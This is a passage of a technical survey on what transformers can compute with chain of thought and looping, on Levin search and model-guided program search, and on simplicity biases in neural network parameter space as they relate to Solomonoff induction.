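A logarithmic number of reasoning tokens does not take a transformer beyond TC0. For an input of a million symbols, log2 n is about 20, and there are only about a million chains of 20 binary tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the transformer would produce, and output its answer. Li and colleagues use this argument to place such transformers in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had placed them in L, a weaker result.

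If the number of reasoning tokens grows linearly with the input length n, a transformer can write down a running state after each input symbol and so simulate any finite-state automaton. It can also compute more than these automata can, because Merrill and Sabharwal prove that t tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. However, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer and its linearly many tokens in roughly n² steps, so the transformer can't solve problems that need much more time than that.

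With polynomially many reasoning tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. For an input of n = 10,000 tokens, however, n² reasoning tokens would take 100 million passes through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running polynomially many passes of a large model is probably impractical.

If the number of reasoning tokens has no limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Such a machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, but it can reconstruct the tape's contents from its reasoning if each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

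### What the proofs assume

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for Turing machines relies on an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a layer gathers information from other positions. Their version averages only over the positions with the highest score, whereas the softmax in real models gives every position some weight. They also slightly change how layers rescale their inputs. Finally, they let the precision grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens, whereas real models usually compute with 16 bits or fewer, however long the text is.

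More recent proofs cover transformers closer to those used in practice. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove that transformers with softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine, given a suitable encoding of relative positions. According to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the number of tokens this requires grows exponentially with the number of machine steps, and the required precision grows in proportion to the number of steps.

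Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction uses softmax attention and needs only a constant number of tokens per machine step, but the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest running time it must handle. Nearly all values in the network are −1, 0 or 1, and extra layers correct small rounding errors. They calculate that 16-bit numbers would suffice for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. This largely removes the objection that transformers need unrealistic precision to simulate computers. However, the construction leaves out some standard transformer components, which they believe it could accommodate.

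Most results showing that a transformer can't solve a problem depend on unproved conjectures, though results showing that it can solve one don't. The proof that one-pass transformers can't solve the permutation task assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, and the results on graphs and on P depend on similar conjectures. No conjecture is needed when precision is constant. Fixed-depth circuits without majority gates provably can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd. A chain of thought can do this by keeping a running tally, so it provably extends what a constant-precision transformer can compute.

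### Tokens, hidden states and loops

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas a hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes at one position, may contain tens of thousands. To pass on more information between reasoning steps, some researchers build models that feed hidden states back into the network without converting them to tokens. One way to do this is looping, which means repeating a block of layers over the whole input.

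*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that the number of loops grows with the depth of a calculation, while the number of chain-of-thought tokens grows with its size. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds. A sufficiently large looped network can do each round in a constant number of loops, whereas a chain of thought in the paper's construction writes the result of each addition separately. With a logarithmic number of loops, a model can solve exactly the problems in TC1, which is like TC0 but with logarithmic depth. With the same number of chain-of-thought tokens instead, it can solve only problems in TC0.

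They also trained both kinds of model. On a version of the permutation task with 64 items, looped models were 0.8% accurate with four loops and 100% accurate with six, the number of rounds pairwise combination needs. Models with a chain of thought were 0.8% accurate with 16 tokens and 100% accurate with 32. Guessing one of 120 permutations would also give 0.8%. On the edit distance between two strings, the advantage was smaller: eight loops reached 90.7%, and 64 tokens reached 94.8%.

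Fewer iterations can involve more computation. Six loops over 64 positions update 384 hidden states, whereas 32 tokens add only 32 new positions. Xu and Sato argue that the delay is still comparable, because current hardware processes many positions at once more efficiently than one at a time.

### The three limits again

The truncated Solomonoff prior limits program length, running time and output length. The theorems clarify which of these limits each way of scaling a transformer relaxes.

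| Resource | Running time | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| wider layers | little change | more room in the weights |
| more layers | more steps in each pass | more room in the weights |
| more loops | more steps in each pass | no change |
| more tokens | more passes | no change |
| longer context | longer chains possible | more room in the prompt |

The last row appears because a transformer can also run programs from its input. A network of modest size can imitate a universal machine and run any program that fits in the prompt, so the number of parameters doesn't limit the program's length. In a prediction task, however, nobody supplies the program, so the network must already contain it in some form, infer it from the data, or find it by search. As with the predictors in Legg's theorem, extra computation adds no information beyond the weights and the prompt, except for any random choices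 made along the way.

The truncated prior has no separate memory limit because a program that runs for s steps can use at most about s cells of memory. Memory matters a great deal for a transformer, however, because an ordinary chain of thought keeps every intermediate token in the context. A window of a million tokens therefore limits it to about a million steps, even for a calculation that needs very little memory. With a fixed window, the model is also no longer equivalent to a Turing machine with an unlimited tape.

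A model can make better use of its context window by writing a stretch of reasoning, condensing the current state of the calculation into a short summary, and continuing from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that the context needed then grows with the memory the calculation uses rather than its running time. The total number of tokens stays proportional to the number of steps.

They tested this by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku. Six layers were enough when the model could summarise its progress. With an ordinary chain of thought, models of the same size trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens became unreliable well before that length. Adding two layers fixed this, but doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This supports their theory over earlier ones that called for greater precision. A larger model with summaries,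 trained on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which takes between one and nine million tokens. This result depends on using an algorithm whose memory needs don't grow with the length of the search.

### Scaling as compression

In the preprint *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*, Wan (2025) claims that more parameters and more intermediate tokens both bring a language model closer to the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(x | y), because both increase the number of steps the model executes. C(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, and here y stands for the model.

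The argument about training builds on the fact that a good predictor can compress data by giving short codes to the symbols it expects. If a sender and a receiver run the same training code, their networks stay identical as they update, so the sender never has to transmit the parameters. The training code and the compressed data together fully describe the original data, so their combined length is an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. Lower training loss makes this upper bound smaller.

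But an upper bound can tighten a great deal on ordinary text and still be too loose to be useful on other data. Suppose a 2,000-bit program generates a million bits that look random. A network that fails to detect the pattern needs about one bit to encode each of them, so its description is about a million bits long, 500 times the length of the program. The description is valid, but more parameters or training will shorten it only if the network finds some of the structure.

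For inference, Wan proves that a computable procedure approaches C(x | y) as its running time t grows. The procedure runs every program up to about the length of x for t steps and reports the length of the shortest one that has printed x. Since idealised transformers can imitate any Turing machine, some series of transformers can carry out this procedure. This doesn't show that trained models do anything similar when they get more steps, because the proof requires those steps to be used to test programs. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model wrote only dots, one for each token a solution would have needed, and did no better than when it answered directly.

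Treating parameters and tokens as two sources of the same steps also hides the difference between parallel and sequential operations. The TC0 results imply that, if the usual conjectures hold, a million parallel operations can't generally replace a million sequential ones. In the permutation experiments, adding layers had a very different effect from adding width, although both add parameters and operations.

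Wan acknowledges that current training may not produce transformers close to those in the proof, which also require infinite precision and idealised attention. The proof therefore shows that scale could be used to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, but not whether the observed gains from scale are related to that approximation.

### Running programs and averaging over them

Solomonoff induction requires more than running one program. In the earlier example of the string 0101, a system that runs only program A predicts 0 with certainty. To get the mixture's probability of 3/4, it must run all four programs, check their output against the data and add up their weights. A system that can run any program can also run very bad predictors, such as one that always predicts 0. General-purpose programming languages can express every computable predictor, but nobody regards them as approximations of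 Solomonoff induction for that reason.

In principle, a transformer could still compute the truncated prior, because with enough tokens it can simulate a Turing machine that computes it. With summaries, it could test one program at a time and keep a running total of the weights, so it wouldn't have to fit all the programs in context at once. But the number of programs to test roughly doubles with each extra bit of program length.

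A model that picks its intermediate tokens at random can also estimate a proportion by trying random cases and counting the successes. Xu and Sato prove that a chain of thought can approximate some counts this way that looped models can't, assuming that some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. In their theorem, the looped models make random choices only when they output a token, so the result depends more on where randomness enters than on hidden states as such. To estimate a Solomonoff-style mixture, a model could draw programs at random with the right probabilities, keep those that reproduce the data, and count what they print next. The theorem gives no evidence that ordinary reasoning models do this.

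### Representing a solution and learning it

All the theorems about classes concern expressivity, meaning that they prove suitable weights exist. Far fewer proofs address whether training finds those weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track the state correctly with a chain of thought in tasks like the permutation example. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for a problem outside TC0, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

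The guarantee is narrower than the corresponding expressivity theorem, which covers lists of every length. For permutations, Huang and colleagues prove that the trained model handles lists only up to a constant factor longer than those it trained on. Further training on the model's own solutions can extend this range, doubling the length at each stage up to the maximum in their setting.

The training data also made the task easier. Huang and colleagues gave the model worked examples with every intermediate state. Li and colleagues did the same in their chain-of-thought experiments, and Brösamle and Eckstein trained their Sudoku models on the complete record of a search algorithm. In all these cases, the researchers already knew a suitable algorithm and showed the network its steps, whereas a universal predictor has to work out the program from the data alone.

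## What it costs to search for the right program

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a program search that works on any problem whose solutions are easy to check. His method, Levin search, runs every possible program, gives shorter ones more time, and stops when one produces a solution that passes the check. It is slower than the best program for the problem by at most a constant factor, however large the problem is. But the constant grows exponentially with the length of that program and is usually enormous.

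### Levin search

Suppose either of two algorithms might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, presents Levin search as extending this idea to all programs. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't get equal shares of the time, and a program p of length ℓ(p) bits gets the fraction 2^−ℓ(p), the same weight it has in the Solomonoff prior.

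If the program needs t(p) steps to produce its solution and check it, it finishes once the whole search has run for about t(p) × 2^ℓ(p) steps. A computer can run this search without true parallelism by working in phases, as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes. In phase i, it runs every program q shorter than i bits for 2^(i−ℓ(q)) steps, which takes at most 2^i steps in total. Program p finishes in the first phase for which 2^i is at least t(p) × 2^ℓ(p). Because the step limit doubles with each phase, the search stops within 4 × t(p) × 2^ℓ(p) steps.

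Each extra bit of program length doubles the compute needed for the search. A million times more compute therefore lets the search reach programs only about 20 bits longer (log2 of a million is 19.9), the equivalent of two and a half characters of plain text.

| Total steps | Longest program within reach, if it runs for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 10^12 | 30 bits |
| 10^18 | 50 bits |
| 10^24 | 70 bits |

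The search can also use its compute to run slower programs. In 2^70 steps, or about 10^21, it can find a 60-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps or a 30-bit program that runs for a trillion. The truncated Solomonoff prior limits program length ℓ(p) and running time t(p) separately, whereas Levin search limits only the sum ℓ(p) + log2 t(p).

### Letting a model choose what to try

Levin search doesn't use anything the problem might reveal about its solution. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) constructs a family of problems where this is very wasteful. The right program for each problem contains a hidden binary number, and a program with the wrong number scores zero, however close it is. A search that uses only the scores has to test about half of the possibilities on average, which is 550 billion programs for a 40-digit binary number. But a solver can calculate the number from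 the first term that the right program prints, using a few arithmetic operations per digit.

A trained model can use clues of this kind. After reading a problem, it gives each program p a probability q(p), and the search divides its time in these proportions. After N steps, program p has run for N × q(p) steps, so it finishes when N reaches t(p)/q(p). The search could also draw programs at random from q and stop each one after t(p) steps. It would then need 1/q(p) attempts on average to draw p, which again takes t(p)/q(p) steps. Blind search is the case where q(p) equals 2^−ℓ(p).

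*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* presents Levin search in this general form, with any probability distribution over programs. *The New AI* describes a variant that adjusts the distribution as the searcher gains experience. Each search is optimal for the distribution it starts from, but the adjustments aren't necessarily optimal.

Take a 60-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps.

| Probability q(p) | Steps to find the program |
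|---|---|
| 2^−60 (blind search) | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| 2^−40 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 2^−20 | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| 2^−100 | 1.3 × 10^33 |

At a billion steps per second, blind search takes about 36,000 years, while a search guided by a model that gives the right program probability q(p) = 2^−20 takes one second. The model's 40 bits of guidance reduce the compute needed by a factor of about a trillion.

These figures leave out the computation needed to run the model. A network with ten billion parameters does roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations per token. If a program takes ten tokens to write, a million attempts take about 2 × 10^17 operations, and the blind search needs only about 5,000 times as much computation as the guided one. The advantage could be much larger for longer programs, because the computation needed to write an attempt grows in proportion to its length, while the computation needed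 for blind search grows exponentially.

Most of a trained model's gain over blind search therefore comes from its training. Trying more candidates also helps, but a thousand times as many make up for only ten missing bits. The model gets its guidance from the training data and the problem statement, so we should expect the largest gains on problems whose solutions resemble something in the training data.

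### Searching a tree of partial solutions

A language model writes a solution one token at a time, so many candidates share the same opening. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) adapted Levin's method to this situation in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, always extends the partial solution with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. If a solution has depth d and probability π, the algorithm visits at most d/π partial solutions before finding it.

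The proof starts from the fact that everything the algorithm visits up to that point has a ratio of depth to probability of at most d/π. The depth of each branch is therefore at most its probability times d/π. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most d/π.

The penalty for depth is necessary because, as Orseau and colleagues show, a search that always extends the most probable partial solution can follow one branch forever. This could happen if a model starts repeating itself and gives each repetition a probability of 1.

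Sharing openings saves some work, but the work still grows exponentially. If a solution lies 20 levels down a binary tree in which all branches are equally likely, the limit d/π allows 21 million visits, although the tree has only about a million partial solutions down to that depth. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a lower bound showing that Levin tree search has to visit nearly all of those partial solutions. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same algorithm to language models, with reasoning steps as the branches.

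### Programs the model neglects

The probabilities in q add up to at most 1, so a model that gives some programs more probability has to give others less. In the last row of the table above, the model gives the right program a probability of 2^−100, perhaps because the training data contained nothing like it. The guided search then takes a trillion times longer than the blind one. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens when they sample from a model. This can reduce q(p) to zero, in which case the search never finds the program.

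One remedy is to spend half the time on the model's proposals and half on blind search. The combination never takes more than twice as long as either method alone, so it has Levin's guarantee again. But in the example, the guaranteed upper limit is 2.3 × 10^21 steps, which is too many to make the neglected program reachable in practice.

Silva's results suggest that better training can't fully solve this problem. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into a search removes at most one bit of the search that remains. One condition is that a candidate's score shows only whether it reproduces the data exactly. A method that looks for clues in the data can avoid this limit, but Silva argues that it will miss some programs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every polynomial-time method fails on almost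 all of some family of targets, even though each target has a short, fast program. That would rule out a search that is both fast and complete, although the targets a fast method misses might be of little interest, such as deliberately scrambled data.

Silva also built an incomplete search system, OMNIS, and tested it on integer sequences and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. For 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, OMNIS found a program that was shorter than the data and predicted terms it had not seen. Many candidates were duplicates, and the successes cover only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences. The successes include Rule 30, a chaotic automaton. For its central column, Silva reports a 74.5-bit program that blind search would need about 10^22 times the program's running time to find.

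### Training data as saved search time

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto of Amazon Web Services base a theory of reasoning models on the effort this search takes. They measure this effort by proper time, the number of steps in a successful run divided by the probability of that run. If several runs would succeed, they use the one with the lowest ratio.

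Proper time divides the length of a run by its probability of success, so lucky guesses don't look efficient. Suppose only brute force can reveal a 40-bit password. One machine tries all 2^40 possibilities. Another guesses the first ten bits and tries every possibility for the other 30. Its runs are about a thousand times shorter, but only one in 1,024 succeeds, so its proper time is still 2^40.

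Levin tree search finds a solution in about its proper time. Repeatedly running a model and waiting for each run to stop may take longer, because even a small chance of an endless run makes the expected time infinite. The solver has to abandon long runs and restart. If it doesn't know the best cutoff, it can vary the cutoff on a fixed schedule, which increases the expected time by a logarithmic factor.

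Training on data D changes the probability of a solution h. If the probability rises from 2^−60 to 2^−20, the search becomes 2^40 times faster. In general, the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up is the number of bits by which training shortens the model's code for h. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this follows from simple algebra once they have defined proper time. They then argue that the largest possible saving is the algorithmic mutual information

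I(h : D) = K(h) − K(h | D),

where K(h | D) is the conditional complexity of h given D. The difference measures how much the data could shorten the best description of the solution.

Reusable parts are one way to shorten the search. If a procedure takes 30 bits to spell out and training gives it a 10-bit name, the search finds solutions that use it about a million times faster. A prompt can also shorten the search, and ten bits of relevant hints make it about a thousand times faster.

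The process that generates the tasks limits how much a solver can learn from examples. If the training examples and the new task are independent draws from the same process, the examples help only by revealing that process, so they save at most as many bits as its shortest description contains. Solutions drawn from the Solomonoff prior would therefore teach a solver almost nothing, because a short program defines the prior and the solutions have little else in common. But the bound assumes a solver that already encodes everything as briefly as possible. An untrained network is far from that, so it could still gain a lot from training on random programs.

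For human text, Achille and Soatto assume that the useful information never runs out. They rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity according to which the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of n tokens grows as n^β, with β around 0.8 for natural language. From a generalised version they derive the logarithm of the speed-up for a solution of T tokens after training on n tokens:

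T^β − βT/n^(1−β), up to a constant factor.

For T = 10,000 and a constant of 1, the maximum is about 1,600 bits. The shortfall is about 500 bits after a million training tokens and 130 bits after a billion, so a thousand times more data cuts it to about a quarter. The formula assumes that the solver recognises and stores each useful fact the first time it appears, which Achille and Soatto admit is unrealistic.

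### Brute force without insight

If learning only saves time, a solver with unlimited time doesn't need to learn. Suppose an untrained search would take 2^60 steps to solve a task. A model with a budget of 2^30 steps must get 30 bits of information from its data. With a budget of 2^50 steps it needs 10 bits, and with 2^60 it needs none. Achille and Soatto call solvers that can rely on exhaustive search savants, because they get perfect scores without acquiring strategies they could use elsewhere. They recommend measuring success per unit of compute and penalising time during training so that a model has to learn.

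The argument proves that a solver with enough compute can get a perfect score without learning, but not that larger models learn less. Training on text rewards better next-token probabilities, however much compute the model will have later. Brute force is also infeasible for most tasks, since a 300-bit solution would take about 10^90 attempts. In practice, extra compute can replace a few tens of bits of learning. That may be enough to raise scores on short problems whose answers are quick to check, so the advice to take compute into account is sound.

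The theory also depends on strong assumptions. It needs a verifier that recognises correct answers, a restriction that Achille and Soatto describe as narrow. The solver must be able to restart or return to an earlier state, so its actions can't have irreversible effects. Tree search may have to store a number of states as large as the proper time, although restarts avoid this. The main theorem doesn't count the computation needed to obtain the model's probabilities, and the paper reports no experiments.

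### One answer or a weighted average

Soatto's earlier abstract, *Scaling Language and World Models*, asked whether language models might be "marching towards the Solomonoff limit", which he considered unattainable. The theory of proper time doesn't answer that question, because it deals with finding one solution that passes a check, whereas Solomonoff induction needs a weighted average over all the programs that fit the data.

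In the earlier example of the string 0101, a search that stops at the first success finds program A and ignores the three others that also fit, so its loss is infinite if a 1 comes next. To average over programs, a system has to keep searching until it finds all those with substantial weight. It can't tell when it has finished, because some of those programs may still be running.

Predicting with only the most heavily weighted program is often almost as good as averaging over many, because with more data a single short program may come to hold nearly all the weight. The two methods differ most when data are scarce and several programs remain plausible.

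A learned q makes search faster but can distort the average. Suppose a system draws programs from q, keeps those that fit the data, and counts their predictions. This estimates a mixture weighted by q, not by program length. The system could correct the estimate by weighting each program's prediction by 2^−ℓ(p)/q(p). But if q gives a ten-bit program a probability of 2^−30, the program turns up about once in a billion draws and then gets a weight of about a million. Nearly all estimates made with a practical number of draws would miss it. More search with a trained model therefore brings the estimate closer to the model's mixture, which may be far from M.

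Achille and Soatto consider a system that draws one program at a time and runs it to the end. Such a system can match the proper time only if it draws programs in proportion to q(p)/t(p). They cite a result that approximating this distribution to within ε takes time doubly exponential in 1/ε, and doing so essentially means running many programs. They suggest training a network to estimate the distribution instead.

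### Search without a reliable check

Levin search must check every result, because a program can output anything. With a reliable check, more attempts raise the chance of finding a correct answer. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts include a correct answer 63% of the time, and 500 include one more than 99% of the time.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 1% of the time. Without a way to check the answers, choosing one at random is right 1% of the time, however many there are. Choosing the most frequent answer works well if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. But if it gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, more attempts make a wrong choice more likely.

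An imperfect check limits how much search can achieve. Suppose a check accepts every correct program but also one in 1,000 wrong ones. It improves the odds that an accepted program is correct by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits. If the model gives the correct program a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million, then about a thousand wrong programs pass for every correct one, and further search doesn't change that proportion. The check would have to accept no more than about one in a million wrong programs for an accepted program to be more likely right than wrong.

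Checking a program takes longer when the task involves chance, because one success could be luck. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) defines a version of Levin search for such tasks. Other tasks have a score but no known maximum, so the solver can't tell whether a better answer exists. Achille and Soatto propose that the solver forecast the benefit of further search and stop when that benefit no longer justifies the extra computation. The solver has to learn to make these forecasts, and they may be wrong.

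Hutter's method avoids the need for a fast check by searching for proofs that a program solves the problem and proofs that bound its running time. It covers all well-defined problems, but *The New AI* notes that the constants in its running time may still make it infeasible. The method also needs a formal statement of what counts as a solution, which many practical questions lack.

A predictor can check programs against past data, though the check is sometimes weak. All four programs in the example reproduce 0101 but continue it differently. More data make the check stricter. There are fewer than 2^61 programs of up to 60 bits, so the chance that any of them reproduces 100 random bits by luck is less than one in 500 billion. OMNIS uses unseen terms in this way to test the programs it finds. The test works best when a short deterministic rule generates the data. If the source is noisy or its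 rule can change, several programs may pass, and the predictor still has to decide how much weight to give each.

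## Which hypotheses a neural network favours

When several programs fit the data, a predictor's forecast depends on how much weight it gives each one. Solomonoff induction sets this weighting by program length. In a neural network, the weighting is implicit and depends on how many parameter settings produce each function, how training moves among those settings, and the training data.

### Functions and their share of parameter space

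Even before training, a network with randomly chosen parameters is far more likely to compute some functions than others. We can calculate these frequencies exactly for a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron multiplies the inputs by weights w1 and w2, adds the products to a number b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw all three parameters uniformly between −1 and 1.

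| Function of the two inputs | Share of parameter volume |
|---|---|
| always 0; always 1 | 27.1% each |
| copy one input; OR; "one particular input but not the other"; the opposites of these (10 functions) | 4.2% each |
| AND and its opposite | 2.1% each |
| XOR ("exactly one input is 1") and its opposite | 0 |

The two constant functions take up more than half the parameter volume. XOR gets none, although a program for it is about as short as one for AND. Volume here favours simple functions overall but excludes some of them.

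Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive a general bound of this kind. If a map turns random inputs into outputs, the probability of output x is at most about

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the map. For a neural network, the inputs to the map are the parameters and the output is the function they produce, written out as a list of answers.

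The bound follows from a counting argument. If an output has a probability of 1/1000, at most 1,000 outputs can be at least that probable. A program can therefore run the map on every input, rank the outputs by probability, and identify this one by its rank, which takes about ten bits. So an output with probability P has a complexity of at most log2(1/P) plus the length of a program for the map. If the map is simple, each complex output must therefore have a low probability.

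Simple outputs can still be rare, because the bound only limits how probable an output can be. Dingle and colleagues report that the bound is tight for most inputs, so a random parameter setting usually gives an output whose probability is near the limit, but many outputs can fall far below it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that the further an output falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. For a network, this suggests that a simple function far below the bound needs unusually regular parameters, which random draws rarely produce.

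The complexity estimate K̃ also misses many patterns that K captures, because researchers typically compute it with lossless compression. A short program can generate the digits of π, for example, but a standard compressor shrinks them no more than it shrinks random digits. A network could therefore follow the bound closely by favouring repetitive outputs, without favouring other outputs that have short programs. Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on systems such as RNA folding, coupled differential equations and a model of financial trading, so applying it to a transformer requires further evidence.

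Depth appears to strengthen the bias towards simplicity. Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* analyses layered machines in which every node computes a Boolean function of all the nodes below it. As the number of layers grows, the distribution of outputs becomes exponentially biased towards simple ones. But a stronger bias isn't necessarily closer to the Solomonoff prior, M, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A machine that nearly always computes a constant function would be much more biased than that.

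### Volume in place of program length

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) proves an error bound for neural networks with parameter volume in place of program length. He starts with a learner that uses programs to predict a label of 0 or 1 for each input in a series. It gives equal weight to every program of exactly T bits and stops any that exceed a fixed limit on running time or memory.

Equal weights still favour short programs, because the bits after a program's end have no effect. A program that needs only ℓ bits appears in 2^(T−ℓ) versions, one for each way of filling in the rest, so its share of the total is 2^−ℓ. For any program p within the limits, Bushnaq shows that

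expected total loss of the learner ≤ C(p) + expected total loss of p,

where C(p) is the length of the shortest equivalent program. This is dominance again, applied to a bounded class. If a 1,000-bit program loses 0.2 bits per label on average, the learner loses at most 0.3 per label over 10,000 labels and 0.201 over a million.

For a network, parameter settings replace programs. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a cube of possible settings, updates it by Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions of all the settings. Take any setting w and any tolerance ε. Let V be the fraction of the cube in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those at w, for every possible input and label. After N labels,

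expected total loss of the learner ≤ log2(1/V) + Nε + expected total loss of w.

To prove this, Bushnaq discards every setting outside that region, which can only lower the probability the learner gives to the data. The region holds a fraction V of the prior, which accounts for log2(1/V) bits. Inside it, each label gets at least 2^−ε times the probability it gets at w, which accounts for at most Nε more bits.

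The term log2(1/V) replaces program length. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, of which 900 have no effect on this function and each of the other 100 must fall in a particular 1/1024 of its range. Then V is 2^−1000, and log2(1/V) is 1,000 bits, which corresponds to a program of that length. The 900 parameters add nothing to this total, and neither would a million more like them. A larger network can therefore favour a simple function as strongly as a small one does, provided that the extra parameters have no effect on the function.

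A smaller tolerance ε reduces the loss on the labels but takes more bits to specify the parameters. If those 100 parameters need precision in proportion to ε, the first two terms for 10,000 labels add up to 1,332 bits at ε = 0.1, 764 at 0.01 and 1,007 at 0.001. With more data, minimising this sum requires specifying the parameters more precisely.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning on neural networks, uses a similar volume, that of the parameter settings whose average loss on the training distribution is within ε of the best. This volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A low λ means that many changes to the parameters leave the loss nearly unchanged. Bushnaq requires a match on every input instead of on average, so his region is smaller and takes more bits to specify. (His closing remarks suggest the opposite, apparently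 by a slip.) His bound holds even if the kind of input changes halfway through, whereas the usual theorems assume that all inputs come from one distribution.

The bound limits total error for a learner that keeps updating on new labels, and it is useful only if a single parameter setting predicts both the old and the new inputs well. A deployed language model with fixed parameters does not update this way, so it can repeat the same mistake on a new kind of input indefinitely unless the context corrects it.

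### Two conjectures

Bushnaq then asks whether learning with networks and learning with bounded programs are nearly the same thing. He offers one conjecture for each direction.

The more plausible conjecture is that bounded program induction predicts almost as well as any network, doing worse by at most log2(1/V) plus the length of a program describing the architecture and some rounding terms. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network.

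The converse conjecture is that Bayesian learning on a network predicts almost as well as any bounded program. It would trail a program p by at most C(p), plus a constant for representing the machine that runs the programs inside the network, plus a tolerance term. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than replacing one programming language with another.

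Bushnaq thinks the converse is false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable real parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a uniform prior over programs. He originally expected the conjecture to hold for every architecture that can simulate a bounded computer, such as a transformer with a chain of thought, but has not been able to prove it.

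The difficulty comes from the parameters that a short program doesn't need. A computer never reads the bits after the end of the program, so they can take any value. A transformer uses all its parameters in every pass, so the spare ones must take values that don't interfere with the program. This reduces the volume of parameter space that implements the program, and Bushnaq's attempted proofs keep giving a penalty of C(p) multiplied by a factor above 1.

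With a factor of 2, a 1,000-bit program could carry a penalty of 2,000 bits. Over a billion labels, the extra 1,000 bits would hardly matter, so even this weaker result would show that the network learns everything in the bounded class. With little data, the doubling could matter a great deal. In the Solomonoff prior, a 60-bit program starts with about a millionth of the weight of a 40-bit one. If the penalty were exactly doubled, it would start with about a trillionth.

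### Polynomials that favour complexity

Critics of singular learning theory object that a function can occupy a large volume of parameter space without being simple. Their example is a model that fits polynomials up to degree four with 15 parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is the product of two others, and so on up to the constant term, which is the product of five. The constant term is close to 0 whenever one of its factors is, but it is close to 1 only if all five factors offset one another.

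Suppose the only data point is f(1) = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit, and the constant function is simpler. But if we draw the parameters uniformly between −2 and 2 and require every coefficient to be within 0.1 of its target, the parameters that give x⁴ fill about 17 times the volume of those that give the constant function. At a tolerance of 0.001, the ratio rises to about 120. The learning coefficient λ is the same for both functions, and the difference comes from a logarithmic correction to the volume. The critics conclude that the theory can't explain why networks generalise well unless we add the premise that simple functions take up more of a network's parameter space.

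Defenders reply that complexity in this theory is always relative to a model, just as program length is relative to a machine. They also consider the example unusual, because its redundancy is built into the formula and is much the same for every polynomial, whereas the redundancy in a neural network depends on the function. For example, some networks with one input compute a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can change without affecting the output. If a function needs only three neurons and the network has four, the spare neuron can have any input weights as long as its output weight is zero.

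The critics accept that this is probably true of neural networks, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. A volume bound holds for any model, but the link between volume and simplicity has to come from the architecture. The counting argument for Dingle and colleagues' bound has the same limitation, because it also applies to polynomials. It can't explain why one architecture generalises better than another. That difference depends on which simple functions each architecture neglects.

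### What gradient descent can find

Bushnaq's learner averages over all parameter settings, whereas gradient descent starts at one setting and improves it in small steps. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Kaarel and Dmitry, Lucius suggests that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning with little compute, though he describes his account as oversimplified. Dmitry objects that training finds only solutions that local improvements can reach, and Lucius agrees that this restriction has a large effect.

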